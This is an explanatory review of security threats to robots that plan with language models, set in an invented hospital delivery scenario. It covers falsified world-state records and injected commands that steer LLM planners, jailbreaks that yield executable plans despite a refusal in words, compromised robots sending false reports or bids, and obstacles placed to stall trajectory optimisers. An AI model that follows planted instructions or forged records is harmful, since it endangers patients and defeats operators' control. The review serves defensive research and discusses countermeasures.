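# Security threats to robot task planning with language models: symbolic plans, trajectories and robot teams

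## How robots plan, and what an attacker can reach

Robot task planning turns an instruction into actions that a robot can carry out. Engineers used to write the possible tasks and their steps by hand. Many newer robots use a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text to read and produce language, to turn an ordinary sentence into a list of steps. Other software turns each step into motion, and when several robots share the work, another procedure decides which one acts. Each of these parts relies on information it receives from elsewhere, so an attacker who can falsify that information can often steer a robot without direct access to its motors.

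The example used throughout is an invented hospital with two delivery robots, A and B, where a nurse types, "Take the antibiotic for bed 12 from the pharmacy to Ward 3." Hospital robots were making deliveries like this before language models. *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) names HelpMate as the first mobile robot built to carry pharmacy supplies and patient records between departments, and lists TUG and HOSPI among the machines in use since. The language model is a recent addition. According to the review *Embodied AI with Foundation Models for Mobile Service Robots* (2025), such models let a delivery robot translate a request into a sequence of actions, infer where its target is and adapt its motion to the people around it.

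### Three levels of planning

The language model starts by breaking the instruction into steps, which is task decomposition. The result is a symbolic plan, a sequence of named actions on named objects:

*go to pharmacy → collect box 12 → go to Ward 3 → hand over box 12*

The plan contains no geometry or timing, so it does not specify which corridor the robot takes, how fast it drives or where the door of Ward 3 is.

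Trajectory optimisation fills that in, one step at a time. For "go to Ward 3" the optimiser looks for a path over time from the pharmacy to the ward that makes a cost as small as possible. A simple version of the cost is:

cost = Σ (change in velocity)² + w × Σ (penalty for closeness to obstacles)

Both sums cover every moment of the journey. Jerky driving raises the velocity term, and near-collisions raise the obstacle term. A larger weight w makes the robot swing wider around obstacles such as a parked trolley, even if it drives less smoothly. Many robots repeat the calculation as they move. In model predictive control, the software uses a physical model of the robot to plan a short stretch ahead, carries out the first part, then plans again from the robot's actual position. Kungurtsev, Di Frenna and colleagues (2025), in *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems*,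 simulated a care robot that used model predictive control to move between the steps of delivering medication and preparing meals. A classical planner, which searches over symbolic actions by explicit rules, put those steps in order.

Task allocation is the choice of which robot does a task, for example the one nearer the pharmacy or the one with the fuller battery. *Scheduling of Missions with Constrained Tasks for Heterogeneous Robot Systems* (2022) treats this as an optimisation problem. In its hospital scenario, five robots must finish six tasks within 100 time units, and none may stand idle for more than 30. The scheduler minimises idle and travelling time while maximising the chance that the mission succeeds. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, use fixed rules instead. Their dispatcher sends each request to a person or a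 robot based on deadlines, staff availability, queues for the lifts and how many robots remain in reserve. Language models can also allocate tasks. The survey *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) describes a design in which a central model assigns the tasks and a separate model on each robot gives feedback on that robot's assignment.

### What passes between the levels

*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of security and privacy in robots that run on large pretrained models, describes the whole chain as a series of functions. The planning module receives the instruction and the observations so far, and returns a plan. A policy module turns the plan and the observations into an action. A control module combines the action with the robot's current state to produce motion commands, and the hardware executes them. Only the planning module receives the instruction,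 so the later modules can't check whether the plan follows the nurse's order.

The hand-offs in the hospital look like this:

| What passes | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, from user to planner | "Antibiotic for bed 12 to Ward 3" | The sender has the right to give the order |
| World state, from sensors and records to planner | Box 12 is on shelf 4 | The record matches the building |
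| Action parameters, from planner to optimiser | The coordinates of Ward 3 | The coordinates belong to the place in the order |
| Messages, between robots and dispatcher | "Robot B is free, battery at 80%" | The report is accurate and comes from B |
| Feedback, from robot to planner | "Box 12 collected" | The robot has the right box |

The world state, the planner's stored description of objects, positions and relations, deserves the most attention because it looks like plain fact. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four kinds of record: objects and their attributes, the relations between them, what the robot can do with them at the current stage of the task, and feedback from earlier actions. A language-model planner typically treats all four as trusted evidence. If a record places box 12 on the wrong shelf, the planner can follow the nurse's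 instruction exactly and still send the robot to that shelf. The trajectory optimiser will not correct the mistake, because its objective has terms for smoothness and clearance but none for whether the shelf is the right one.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a typical robot as a user interface, a planner, a translator from plans to commands and a low-level controller, and says that security can fail at every boundary between them. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write that faults spread from perception towards action, so that a misrecognised object leads to flawed reasoning, then an unsafe plan, then a dangerous action.

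### Access, knowledge and goals

An adversary needs some way in. Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, drew up a list for a single ground robot that works with a nearby server and a language model in the cloud. It covers a user who types a malicious command or passes one on unwittingly, someone on the network who can read or alter traffic, an outside service that returns doctored content, a camera or scene that supplies manipulated images, and a person with long physical access to the robot's wiring. They also treat the cloud model itself as untrusted. They leave out corrupted training data, on the ground that the robot's owner does not control the model, and they leave out teams of robots. A hospital with two robots has to put both back. Its adversary might therefore reach the system through:

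- a command typed at a ward terminal
- an object in the room, such as a printed sign in the corridor
- the data from which the model learned
- the wireless link between the dispatcher and the robots
- robot B, once somebody else controls it

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system, which Huang, V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, divide into three grades. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's internal weights (the numbers set by training) and the robot's full command interface. A gray-box attacker knows part of it, perhaps which language model does the planning, and has no access to the motor controllers or hardware safety filters. A black-box attacker can only speak or type to the robot like any other user. Huang and colleagues regard white-box attacks as the strongest test of a system's worst case but the least practical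 to carry out, because they require an insider or a leak. The labels vary across the field. Huang and colleagues give "no-box" as another name for black-box, while Gong and colleagues count "none" as a fourth grade.

An attacker can have good access but little knowledge, or the reverse. A visitor who tapes a sign to a corridor wall may know nothing about the model, while an employee of the model's supplier may know every weight but never enter the hospital.

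An attacker's most obvious goal is to cause harm, such as a collision or giving a patient the wrong drug. An attacker may also want a wrong result that injures nobody, such as a box in the wrong cupboard, or may only want to delay or stop the work. Nagaraja and colleagues add the theft of sensitive data. Delay can be serious in a hospital and may take very little to cause. A simulation by Siwek and Świetlicka, based on 33,079 transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg, shows how much deliveries can depend on shared equipment, though they did not study attacks. In one scenario, with people doing all the carrying, increasing lift capacity from two units to four cut the share of late deliveries from 55.11% to 3.18%. The result depends on assumed staffing and deadlines, so it is weak evidence about Freiburg itself. But it suggests that an attacker who could keep the lifts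 busy might delay the medicine without reaching either robot.

### Describing an attack

Terms such as "backdoor" or "prompt injection" name a technique and leave open where the attacker got in. Prompt injection, for instance, is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction, and the text may come from a sign, a retrieved document or another robot. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey largely by the same Wuhan University group that wrote *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, deal with this by describing every attack in four parts:

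A = ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩

B₀ is the entry point, the first part of the system that the adversary corrupts directly. M is the technical mechanism the adversary uses, P is the path the corruption then takes through the system, and E is the final effect.

Suppose an attacker changes a record in the hospital's world state so that the box for bed 12 appears to be the box for bed 21. The entry point is the world state, and the mechanism is a false record. The plan now includes the step "collect box 21", which is converted into the coordinates of a different shelf and a trajectory to it. The effect is that the robot delivers the wrong medicine to Ward 3. The nurse's command is genuine, the cameras work, the optimiser finds a good path, and the language model receives no improper request that it could refuse.

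Sorting attacks by entry point is useful in practice because the same wrong delivery can need different repairs, depending on how the attacker caused it. A better obstacle detector, for example, would not fix the false record. Liu and colleagues apply the rule strictly in their survey. If somebody plants hidden behaviour in a model during training and a picture on the wall later sets it off, they count the training process as the entry point and the picture as only the trigger. The rule is harder to apply to models that fuse perception, reasoning and action, and they acknowledge that classifying attacks on these models involves judgement.

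### Security and safety

Safety covers every way a robot can cause harm, including misread sensors, planning errors and unstable control. Security concerns failures that somebody causes on purpose. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives the example of a robot that overlooks an obstacle, which is a safety failure whatever the reason. If the robot overlooks it because someone has put up a pattern designed to fool the camera, the failure also has a security cause, even though the collision may be identical to one caused by a mistake.

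Robotics researchers have long worked on preventing accidents. *PROTEA* (2026), which proposes a defence for robot planners, traces that work from obstacle avoidance to rules in temporal logic, a formal language for order and time that can rule out unsafe sequences of tasks. These methods still help when there is an attacker. But engineers guarding against accidents can estimate how often a sensor fails, and an attacker will look for cases that the estimate left out.

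A robot can also be insecure while behaving safely. *AuthGuard-R* calls this "safety-compliant mission hijacking" in its subtitle. In the hospital, a collision monitor would not detect an attack in which robot A drives slowly, gives way to every patient and delivers the antibiotic to a ward that the attacker chose.

Researchers differ on how safety relates to security. Nagaraja and colleagues add safe physical behaviour to the three traditional security objectives of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Gong and colleagues treat safety as a consequence of security and privacy risks and don't give it a separate heading. Both choices make sense for studying attacks, but a hospital would still need to distinguish the causes of a failure, because different people would fix a sensor fault and a forged record.

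### Five outcomes, and why their rates differ

Studies of attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach a stated goal. The goal varies a great deal. Suppose the attacker wants robot A to bring the wrong drug to Ward 3. Five outcomes might count as success:

1. The model accepts the request, or accepts false information as true.
2. The model produces a plan that serves the attacker.
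3. The plan is executable: the robot has the skills it calls for, the objects exist and the robot can reach them.
4. The robot executes the plan and the wrong box arrives.
5. The intended harm follows, and a patient receives the wrong drug.

An attack can fail at several stages. Huang and colleagues report that ordinary jailbreaks (inputs that make a model comply with requests its safety training should make it refuse) often produce plans that contain logical errors or call functions the robot does not have. Even a robot that reaches its destination may not cause harm. Siwek and Świetlicka point out that staff may still have to load a delivery robot and confirm receipt, so a nurse might catch the wrong box at the door. Harm also depends on circumstances, since "move forward" is harmless in an empty hall but dangerous with a person in front of the robot.

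A model can refuse in words and still output an executable plan. Huang and colleagues list this mismatch among the known weaknesses of these systems. A study that counted refusals would score such a case as a failed attack.

The best illustration of the problem comes from *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, because its authors measured two outcomes in the same experiment. They planted false records in the world state of simulated robots in three test environments, covering household tasks, robot-arm manipulation and indoor interaction. Then they counted how often the plan adopted the attacker's goal and how often that goal held in the simulator at the end. These are the averages for the three language models they used as planners:

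| Planner | Plan adopts the attacker's goal | Goal holds after execution |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.12% | 45.75% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 97.04% | 47.77% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 79.06% | 46.44% |

GPT-5.6-luna's plans make it look the hardest of the three planners to fool, by about 18 percentage points. But the planners are only about two points apart when measured by what the simulated robots did, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro marginally best. Missing actions, unreachable objects and unmet preconditions stopped many of the corrupted plans, and they stopped a larger share of DeepSeek's than of the other planners'.

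The ranking of attacks can also change depending on whether success is measured in the plan or after execution. On the household tasks, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as planner, a jailbreak based on deceptive framing corrupted 75.00% of plans, while a plainly worded injected command corrupted 66.18%. After execution, the plain command had the higher success rate, at 32.15% compared with 20.59% for the jailbreak. If one paper reports a 75% success rate for an attack and another reports 32%, a reader therefore can't tell which attack is more dangerous without knowing what each paper counted.

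Liu and colleagues computed both rates only over tasks that the robot had completed correctly without an attack. This is sensible, since we learn little about an attack from tasks the robot fails anyway. But with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the arm completed only 25.33% of its tasks without an attack, so the 42.11% execution rate for that environment describes about a quarter of the task set. Dividing by all attempted tasks could give a very different rate for the same robot.

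None of these percentages measures injury or damage. The group ran one demonstration on a real humanoid robot, which was supposed to walk a fixed route and return. Given a false description of its surroundings, the robot left the route and headed for a computer, as the attacker intended, but harmed nobody. The researchers wrote the robot's world state by hand, so the demonstration did not test whether a real attacker could corrupt it.

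### Robots with no visible plan

Some robots combine the levels in a single model. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and directly produces actions, which may be continuous motion commands. Gong and colleagues describe such models as spanning the planning and policy modules. The robot may go from the nurse's instruction to turning its wheels without producing a written list of steps.

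In that case a researcher cannot measure whether the model produced a bad plan, and has to judge an attack by the motion or its result. With a symbolic plan, separate software can compare "go to Ward 5" with the nurse's order and stop the robot before it leaves the pharmacy. It cannot make that check on a stream of wheel speeds, which does not name a ward. The survey by Liu and colleagues concludes that the action commands may then be the only place where outside software can enforce a limit, and proposes that designers make these models expose more, such as their uncertainty or an estimate of safety cost. Kungurtsev and colleagues prefer to keep the levels separate, with explicit planning rules above and a physical model of the robot below, because they argue that guarantees of safe operation have to come from something other than learning from data. A hospital could inspect those rules,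 but a false record of which box is which would still cause a rule-based planner to produce a bad plan.

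## False reports in robot teams before language models (1982–2023)

Robots in a team act on one another's reports about where each robot is, which corridor is blocked and who has taken which job. Research on the effects of false reports began with groups of computers, decades before robots could communicate in sentences. The limits it identified still apply to what a team can achieve when an attacker controls one member.

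### The Byzantine generals

Lamport, Shostak and Pease described the basic problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). Generals camped around a city can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. Traitors may do anything, including telling different people different things. By analogy, a Byzantine robot is a team member that may behave arbitrarily, including by lying.

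Two robots and a dispatcher are too few to solve this problem. Suppose robots A and B will meet in a narrow corridor, and the dispatcher must tell both to keep left or both to keep right. A receives "keep left" from the dispatcher, but B reports that the dispatcher told it "keep right". A can't tell whether B is lying or the dispatcher sent two different orders, because it receives the same messages in both cases. Since the dispatcher may be honest, each robot has to obey the order it received. A dishonest dispatcher can therefore tell one robot to keep left and the other to keep right, and they meet head-on.

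Lamport and colleagues showed that coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 participants. If a method worked with only 3m, three generals could use it by each simulating m participants. A single traitor among the three would control only m simulated participants, so the method would let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible. The same limit applies even if the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

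Four participants can cope with one traitor. The commander sends the order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what he received to the other two, and each then takes the majority of his three values. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true copies. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three values, so they make the same choice. This takes nine messages. Coping with two traitors among seven participants takes 156 messages, because the lieutenants must also relay what others relayed to them.

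These limits apply to messages whose content the sender controls completely. With unforgeable signatures, B could not invent an order from the dispatcher, and Lamport and colleagues found that the problem can then be solved for any number of traitors. But signatures only prove who sent a message, so robot B can still sign a false statement about its own position. The four-participant method also assumes that every message arrives, which is hard to guarantee when robots drive in and out of radio range.

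### Averaging when one value is false

Robot teams often have to agree on a number, such as the position of a target they are tracking. In linear consensus, each robot repeatedly replaces its value with a weighted average of its own and those of the robots it can hear. One robot that keeps broadcasting the same false number can pull every other robot's value towards that number.

The standard remedy is W-MSR (weighted mean subsequence reduced), which LeBlanc and colleagues published in 2013. Before averaging, each robot drops up to F of the highest values strictly above its own and up to F of the lowest strictly below it (*Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions*, 2024). F is the number of bad neighbours the designer wants to tolerate.

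A robot with the value 5 might receive the values 4, 5, 6 and a false 50 from its neighbours. The equally weighted mean of all five numbers is 14. With F = 1, the robot discards 50 and 4, then averages 5, 5 and 6 to get 5.33. It discards the honest 4 because it cannot tell which extreme value is false. If the bad neighbour reports 5.9 instead of 50, the robot discards 6 and 4 and keeps the false value, but the false value has little effect on the mean, which is 5.3.

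Discarding extreme values can prevent honest robots from agreeing when there are too few links between groups. Suppose ten robots form two groups of five, and each robot receives values from everyone else in its group and from exactly one robot in the other. One group starts at 0 and the other at 10. With F = 1, every robot discards the single value from outside its group as extreme, so the groups never agree, even though no robot sends a false value. This happens even though the network is well connected by the usual measure, since an attacker would have to remove five robots to disconnect it. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) attributes such failures to the lack of information from outside each group.

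Graph robustness measures that flow of information. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) calls a network r-robust if, in every pair of non-empty groups with no shared members, at least one group contains a robot with r or more neighbours outside that group. The ten robots' network is only 1-robust. If a network is (2F + 1)-robust and no honest robot has more than F bad neighbours, W-MSR guarantees that the honest robots converge on one value within the range of their starting values. That value may still be wrong if the honest robots' sensors were wrong.

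For F = 1 the network must be 3-robust, which requires at least five robots even if they can all hear one another. Four are too few because they can be split into two pairs, leaving each robot with only two neighbours outside its pair. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) reports that for any F, W-MSR fails on some 2F-robust network, so the robustness requirement cannot be lowered in general.

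A weaker condition suffices if a bad robot has to tell everyone the same thing, as it might on a shared radio channel. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) calls such a robot malicious and treats it as a milder case of a Byzantine one. LeBlanc and colleagues found that, with at most F malicious robots in the whole team, it is necessary and sufficient for the network to be (F + 1, F + 1)-robust, a result restated in *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017). Roughly, this means that in any two separate groups, at least F + 1 robots in total must each have at least F + 1 neighbours outside their own group.

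### False bids for a task

Averaging suits a quantity that every robot is trying to estimate, but in task allocation each robot has its own cost for doing a job, and those costs ought to differ. The consensus-based bundle algorithm, which Choi, Brunet and How published in 2009, is a well-known decentralised method for allocating tasks. Each robot adds tasks one at a time to an ordered list, called its bundle, and records a bid for each. Neighbours then exchange records of the best bid for each task and who made it. A robot that finds a better bid than its own drops that task and every task it added later, because it calculated the later bids assuming it would do the lost task first. The robots repeat both stages until their records agree. The original algorithm gives each task to the robot with the highest score, but when bids are costs, the lowest bid wins.

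Suppose the hospital buys a third robot, C, and each robot bids the number of minutes it needs to deliver the antibiotic. A needs 12 minutes and B needs 9. C needs 15, but an attacker controls it and reports 2. C wins the job and parks in a corridor. Without the lie, B would have delivered the antibiotic. The consensus stage works as designed, because all three robots agree that C made the lowest bid.

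Filtering outliers does not solve this, because the auction is designed to pick an extreme value, the lowest bid. The mean of the three bids, 7.67 minutes, does not match any robot's actual time. A rule that discarded the lowest bid would remove C's 2, but it would also remove the best robot whenever all the robots were honest. C could also exploit the rule by bidding 10, since the team would then discard B's honest 9 and choose C.

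Evidence about C itself is more useful. Suppose C would have to drive 600 metres, by way of the pharmacy, at a top speed of 1 metre per second. The trip would take at least 10 minutes, so the team can reject any lower bid from C, and any bid it accepts from C will lose to B's bid of 9 minutes. This check requires a source other than C to report C's position.

A deadline works without position data. If the team allows one minute beyond the winning bid, it gives up on C after 3 minutes and reassigns the job. If B is still free and no further away, the antibiotic arrives after 12 minutes. C can cause a longer delay with a less extreme lie. If it bids 8 minutes, the team waits 9 minutes and the antibiotic arrives after 18. The team also has to bar C from the next auction, or C can cause the same delay again.

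The problem extends well beyond auctions. *RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) examined 34 published protocols for coordinating robots and found a version of the problem in every one. In each protocol, the robots make group decisions using local information that other robots often can't verify. In the warehouse protocols, for instance, a compromised robot could delay goods, block other robots or put objects in the wrong place. The survey is good evidence that the weakness is common, but it does not measure how often attacks on each protocol would succeed.

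### One robot with several identities

Any method that counts robots fails if one robot can pose as several, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. In the averaging example, the robot that reports 50 could add a second identity that also reports 50. With F = 1, its neighbour would discard 4 and only one of the 50s, so the mean of the remaining values (5, 5, 6 and 50) would rise from 5.33 to 16.5. Voting has the same weakness, and most planning algorithms for robot teams rely on some form of it, according to Tech Briefs' *Technique Provides Security for Multi-Robot Systems*.

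In *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks*, Gil, Kumar and colleagues (2017) proposed a defence against a single robot that invents many fake clients. Walls and furniture reflect a radio signal differently depending on where it came from, so several "robots" transmitting from one place can be detected. Tech Briefs reports a test with Wi-Fi transmitters and an autonomous helicopter. Gandhi and colleagues note a practical drawback: robots have to spin in a circle to collect the signals. Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025) stress in *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* that radio evidence is also uncertain.

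A simpler option for a hospital that owns all its robots is to give each one a cryptographic key before deployment and ignore messages without a valid key. An attacker who steals B's key can still pose as B, but cannot invent a fourth or fifth robot.

### Leaving the agreed path

A compromised robot can also send exactly the reports its controller expects while driving somewhere else. Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues (2023) call this a plan-deviation attack in *HoLA Robots*. In their setting, a central computer plans collision-free paths for all the robots, and each robot reports its own location. Robot B could therefore claim to be on its way to Ward 3 while entering a room that is closed to robots.

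The defence has two parts. First, robots report which other robots they see, and the central computer compares the sightings with the plan. If robot A should have passed robot B at a certain junction but does not report seeing it, the computer raises an alarm. Second, the computer announces only part of the plan at a time, so a compromised robot doesn't know where all the others will be and can't be sure that a detour will go unseen. Before each announcement, an algorithm looks for detours into the forbidden area that the robot could be sure would go unseen, and shortens the announcement if it cannot rule them out.

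This gives a guarantee against cautious attackers, which deviate only when certain of escaping detection. Wardega and colleagues also simulated bold attackers, which deviate even when they might be caught. They used 100 planning problems on a 32 × 32 grid with about 200 obstacles and between 10 and 100 robots, each able to see only the adjacent squares. When the central computer relied only on self-reported locations, it missed nearly all the bold attackers' trips into the forbidden area. With the full defence and 100 robots, it missed 22% of them.

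In tests where the computer announced one step at a time, it missed 80% of forbidden trips without mutual observation and 16% with it. When it announced more than 25 steps ahead, these rates rose to almost 94% and 64%. Mutual observation therefore prevents most misses when steps are announced one at a time, but it is much less effective if the robots know the plan far in advance.

The defence depends on robots meeting often. Attackers that went unseen for fewer than 15 steps at a time succeeded less than 10% of the time, while gaps of 40 steps raised the success rate to about 70%. Robots in a small hospital fleet would spend most of their time in such gaps. Fixed cameras could fill them, and Wardega and colleagues say their method extends to cameras. They also assume that compromised robots cannot coordinate, but two that did might confirm each other's false locations.

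### Accusations and blocklists

Detecting a bad robot is of limited use if the team keeps using its reports, and W-MSR never excludes any robot. Another drawback is that the team's shared value follows a change only after at least F + 1 honest robots observe it. If only one robot sees that a corridor has flooded, the others may discard its report as an outlier.

Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues proposed an alternative in a second paper, *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023). A robot that detects a false report from another broadcasts a signed accusation. The accusation might also be false, so the other robots conclude only that at least one of the two is bad. Each robot pairs accusers with the robots they accused, forming as many pairs as possible without using any robot twice, then ignores observations from all the paired robots.

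In an example with seven robots, robots 1 and 6 report false sightings of a target. Robot 0 accuses 1, robot 5 accuses 6, and robot 3 accuses both. The algorithm pairs 0 with 1 and 3 with 6, and blocks all four. Reports from honest robots 0 and 3 no longer count, but these robots can still follow the target and pass on messages. Robots 2, 4 and 5 remain trusted. The method blocks at most one honest robot for each bad one, and it blocks every bad robot if each can be paired with a different honest accuser. Both results hold only if honest robots never make a mistaken accusation.

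The largest simulation had 200 honest robots and 100 compromised ones following a moving target. The compromised robots continuously broadcast false sightings. Every honest robot had blocked all 100 within 400 steps according to the paper's text, or about 200 according to the caption of its graph. In the same test, W-MSR with F = 100 prevented news of the target from spreading through the team. With F = 15, some robots followed the target while the attackers continued to mislead others.

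In a clock test with 100 honest and 45 compromised robots, false messages pushed clocks 1,000 steps ahead until about step 400, when the team finished blocking the attackers. In a third simulation, with 120 honest and 50 compromised robots, robots worked out their positions from one another. Position errors began near 20 metres and fell to normal once the team had blocked the attackers. These attackers lied constantly, so witnesses had many chances to catch them, but a robot that lied once, at the right moment, could do its damage before any witness accused it.

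Wardega and colleagues describe the W-MSR condition as (2F + 1)-connectivity, which is too weak to guarantee agreement. The two groups of five meet it for F = 1 and still never agree. The error does not affect their simulations, but it makes the comparison of network requirements less exact than it looks. Their own method suits large teams better than small ones. If A and B are the only robots in the hospital and one accuses the other, the algorithm blocks both.

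### Shutting down a robot that misbehaves

A robot whose messages are blocked can still drive into somebody. *RoboRebound*, the 2025 paper that surveyed the 34 protocols, deals with this by putting two small trusted chips in every robot. One sits between the sensors and the main computer, and the other between the main computer and the motors and radio. The paper assumes that an attacker can reprogram the main computers of up to f robots but cannot alter the chips, because that would take time and special equipment.

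The chips keep a tamper-evident record of what the main computer received and sent. At regular intervals, the robot must ask other robots to audit its log. An auditor runs the same control program on the logged inputs and, if the outputs match the log, issues a token that expires after a set time. A robot without valid tokens from f + 1 others goes into a safe mode, such as a motor cut-off. At least one of those f + 1 auditors must be honest, so a misbehaving robot cannot renew its tokens by asking only its accomplices.

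Gandhi and colleagues simulated 25 robots moving as a flock to a destination in an arena 100 metres square. At 15 seconds an attacker took over one robot, which then broadcast false positions in the names of the others. The others stopped short of the destination to avoid colliding with robots that were not there. With RoboRebound switched on, the compromised robot disturbed the flock briefly, failed its audits and shut down, and the others finished roughly where they would have without an attack. The researchers present this single attack as an illustration and base their case for the system's security on the argument about logs and tokens.

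The chips cost about €3 each, and their programs are 106 and 145 lines long, short enough for a person to check. Gandhi and colleagues ran this setup on a real wheeled robot but tested the attack only in simulation.

An audit might also catch C's false bid. If the control program computes bids from sensor readings, an auditor who replays C's log would get 15 where C reported 2. The experiments covered only flocking, so nobody has shown that this works for bids. The chips record the sensor's output, so an attacker who fools the sensor itself would pass the audit. Replay also requires a deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input, so the method would not transfer directly to teams of language models that sample their answers.

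A small fleet is again at a disadvantage. To tolerate one bad robot, each honest robot needs tokens from two others, so the fleet must have at least four robots. With only three, the bad robot can refuse to audit the two honest ones, and both shut down.

### Analysing a robot team

These defences make different assumptions, so a hospital could not choose between them on success rates alone.

| Defence | Bad robots it allows | Communication it needs | What it checks | When a bad robot loses its influence |
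|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaying orders | m among 3m + 1 | Everyone reaches everyone | Whether copies of an order match | Never excluded |
| W-MSR | F near any honest robot | A (2F + 1)-robust network | Whether a value is extreme | Never excluded |
| Mutual observation | Several, if they act separately | Contact with a central computer | Sightings against the plan | After an alarm, if the operator acts |
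| Blocklist | As many as honest robots can accuse in separate pairs | Accusations reach every honest robot | Reports against what witnesses saw | Within 400 steps in the tracking test |
| RoboRebound | f | Honest auditors within range | Commands against logged inputs | When its tokens expire |

Every guarantee depends on the number of bad robots, which is the hardest to settle because nobody can measure it in advance. If all the robots run the same software, an attacker who can take over one may be able to take over all of them, and a design for F = 1 offers little protection. Network requirements are easier to check, but they have to hold throughout the job, and a team that is well connected in the pharmacy may lose some of those connections when half of its robots are in a lift.

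The analyst also has to sort the robots' claims by who else could confirm them. A camera can confirm a position and a nurse can confirm a delivery, but B's battery level may be impossible for anyone else to confirm. Anand and Pappas (2026) point out in *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* that W-MSR filters values without verifying any of them. Verification takes effort that the team could have spent on its task.

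How quickly the team must exclude a bad robot depends on what that robot can do before it is excluded. Gandhi and colleagues cite warehouse robots that travel at 8 metres per second. Such a robot could cover 32 metres in the four seconds between audits in their simulations. A hospital robot moving at 1 metre per second would cover only 4 metres, but that may be enough to reach a patient's bed.

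## Attacks on trajectory planners (2020–2024)

A robot plans its motion around obstacles, so an attacker can change the plan by moving an object, without sending a false message or tampering with the robot's software. In the hospital, somebody might push a trolley into the corridor as robot A approaches. If the trolley blocks the way, a nurse can move it. Since 2020, researchers have also studied ways to place objects so that a route stays open but is hard for the planning software to find in time.

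### How an obstacle changes the cost

The cost described earlier, which adds jerky driving to closeness to obstacles, is one case of a more general form. Vemprala and Kapoor (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, describe a trajectory planner as software that chooses x to minimise:

w_d J_d(x) + w_c J_c(x, a)

Here x contains the numbers that describe the trajectory, such as positions and velocities, and a describes the surroundings, including obstacle positions. J_d measures how far the trajectory departs from what the designer wants, such as smooth motion, and J_c penalises collisions and near-collisions. The weights w_d and w_c set the importance of J_d and J_c.

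The planner chooses x but does not control a. Anyone who moves an obstacle changes a, and so changes the problem the optimiser must solve. Vemprala and Kapoor realised that an attacker could use this to make the problem harder, as well as to obstruct the robot. They ran the planner for a robot crossing a flat area with one obstacle, placing the obstacle in each cell of a grid in turn. The planner failed for some obstacle positions, and for others it succeeded but needed many more iterations.

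### Slow convergence and local minima

An iterative optimiser starts from a rough trajectory and improves it step by step. The simplest method, gradient descent, computes the slope of the cost and moves downhill. Its speed depends on the cost's curvature. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the cost's second derivatives, give the curvature along the Hessian's main directions. The condition number, κ, is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. The cost is shaped like a round bowl when κ is 1 and like a long, narrow valley when κ is large. The valley's steep sides force the optimiser to take small steps, so it makes slow progress along the gently sloping floor.

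A cost with two variables shows how much this matters:

f(u, v) = ½(u² + κv²)

The minimum is at u = v = 0, and the curvatures are 1 and κ. The best fixed step size is 2/(1 + κ). Each step then multiplies u by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) and v by its negative, so the distance to the minimum shrinks by the same factor every time. For κ = 2 the factor is 1/3, and five steps cut the error to below 1%. For κ = 100 it is 99/101, and the same reduction takes about 230 steps.

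An obstacle can raise the condition number κ. Suppose the smoothness term has a curvature of 1 in both directions, so that κ = 1. A trolley then adds a penalty with a curvature of 99 in the direction towards it and zero in the direction along its side. The total curvatures are now 100 and 1, so κ = 100.

Most trajectory planners use better methods than gradient descent. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature, so it takes long steps along the valley and short ones across it. It solves the two-variable example in one step at any condition number. Because a full Hessian is slow to compute, quasi-Newton methods such as BFGS estimate the curvature from how the slope changes between steps. BFGS would need at most two steps on the same example if it chose the best length for each.

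Real trajectories have many more variables, and their curvature changes from place to place, so BFGS can have a poor estimate of it. Vemprala and Kapoor write that a high condition number generally slows BFGS and Newton's method too. That is plausible for real planning problems, but the jump from 5 steps to 230 exaggerates what an attacker could do to a quasi-Newton solver.

Other failures would persist however long the solver ran. Suppose a trolley stands in the middle of a wide corridor and the path passes y metres to one side of its centre. A simple cost function is y² + 4e^(−y²), where the last term is the obstacle penalty. Driving straight through the trolley has a cost of 4, while passing 1.18 metres to the left or right has a cost of 2.39. But the penalty is symmetric, so the slope at y = 0 is zero and an optimiser that starts with the straight line will stay there.

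Two trolleys can also create a local minimum, a path with a lower objective value than all its neighbours but a higher one than some route elsewhere. The path might run between the trolleys when the robot could have gone around both. Because the objective penalises collisions but does not forbid them, the optimiser can settle on a path through an obstacle.

### The 2020 experiments

The attacker in Vemprala and Kapoor's experiments was a second robot sharing the space with its target. It had no access to the target's cost function or solver, so it couldn't calculate the condition number. Instead, it observed how far the target turned from its normal direction of travel. Vemprala and Kapoor reasoned that a large turn meant the plan was sensitive to the obstacle's position, which suggested a poorly conditioned problem.

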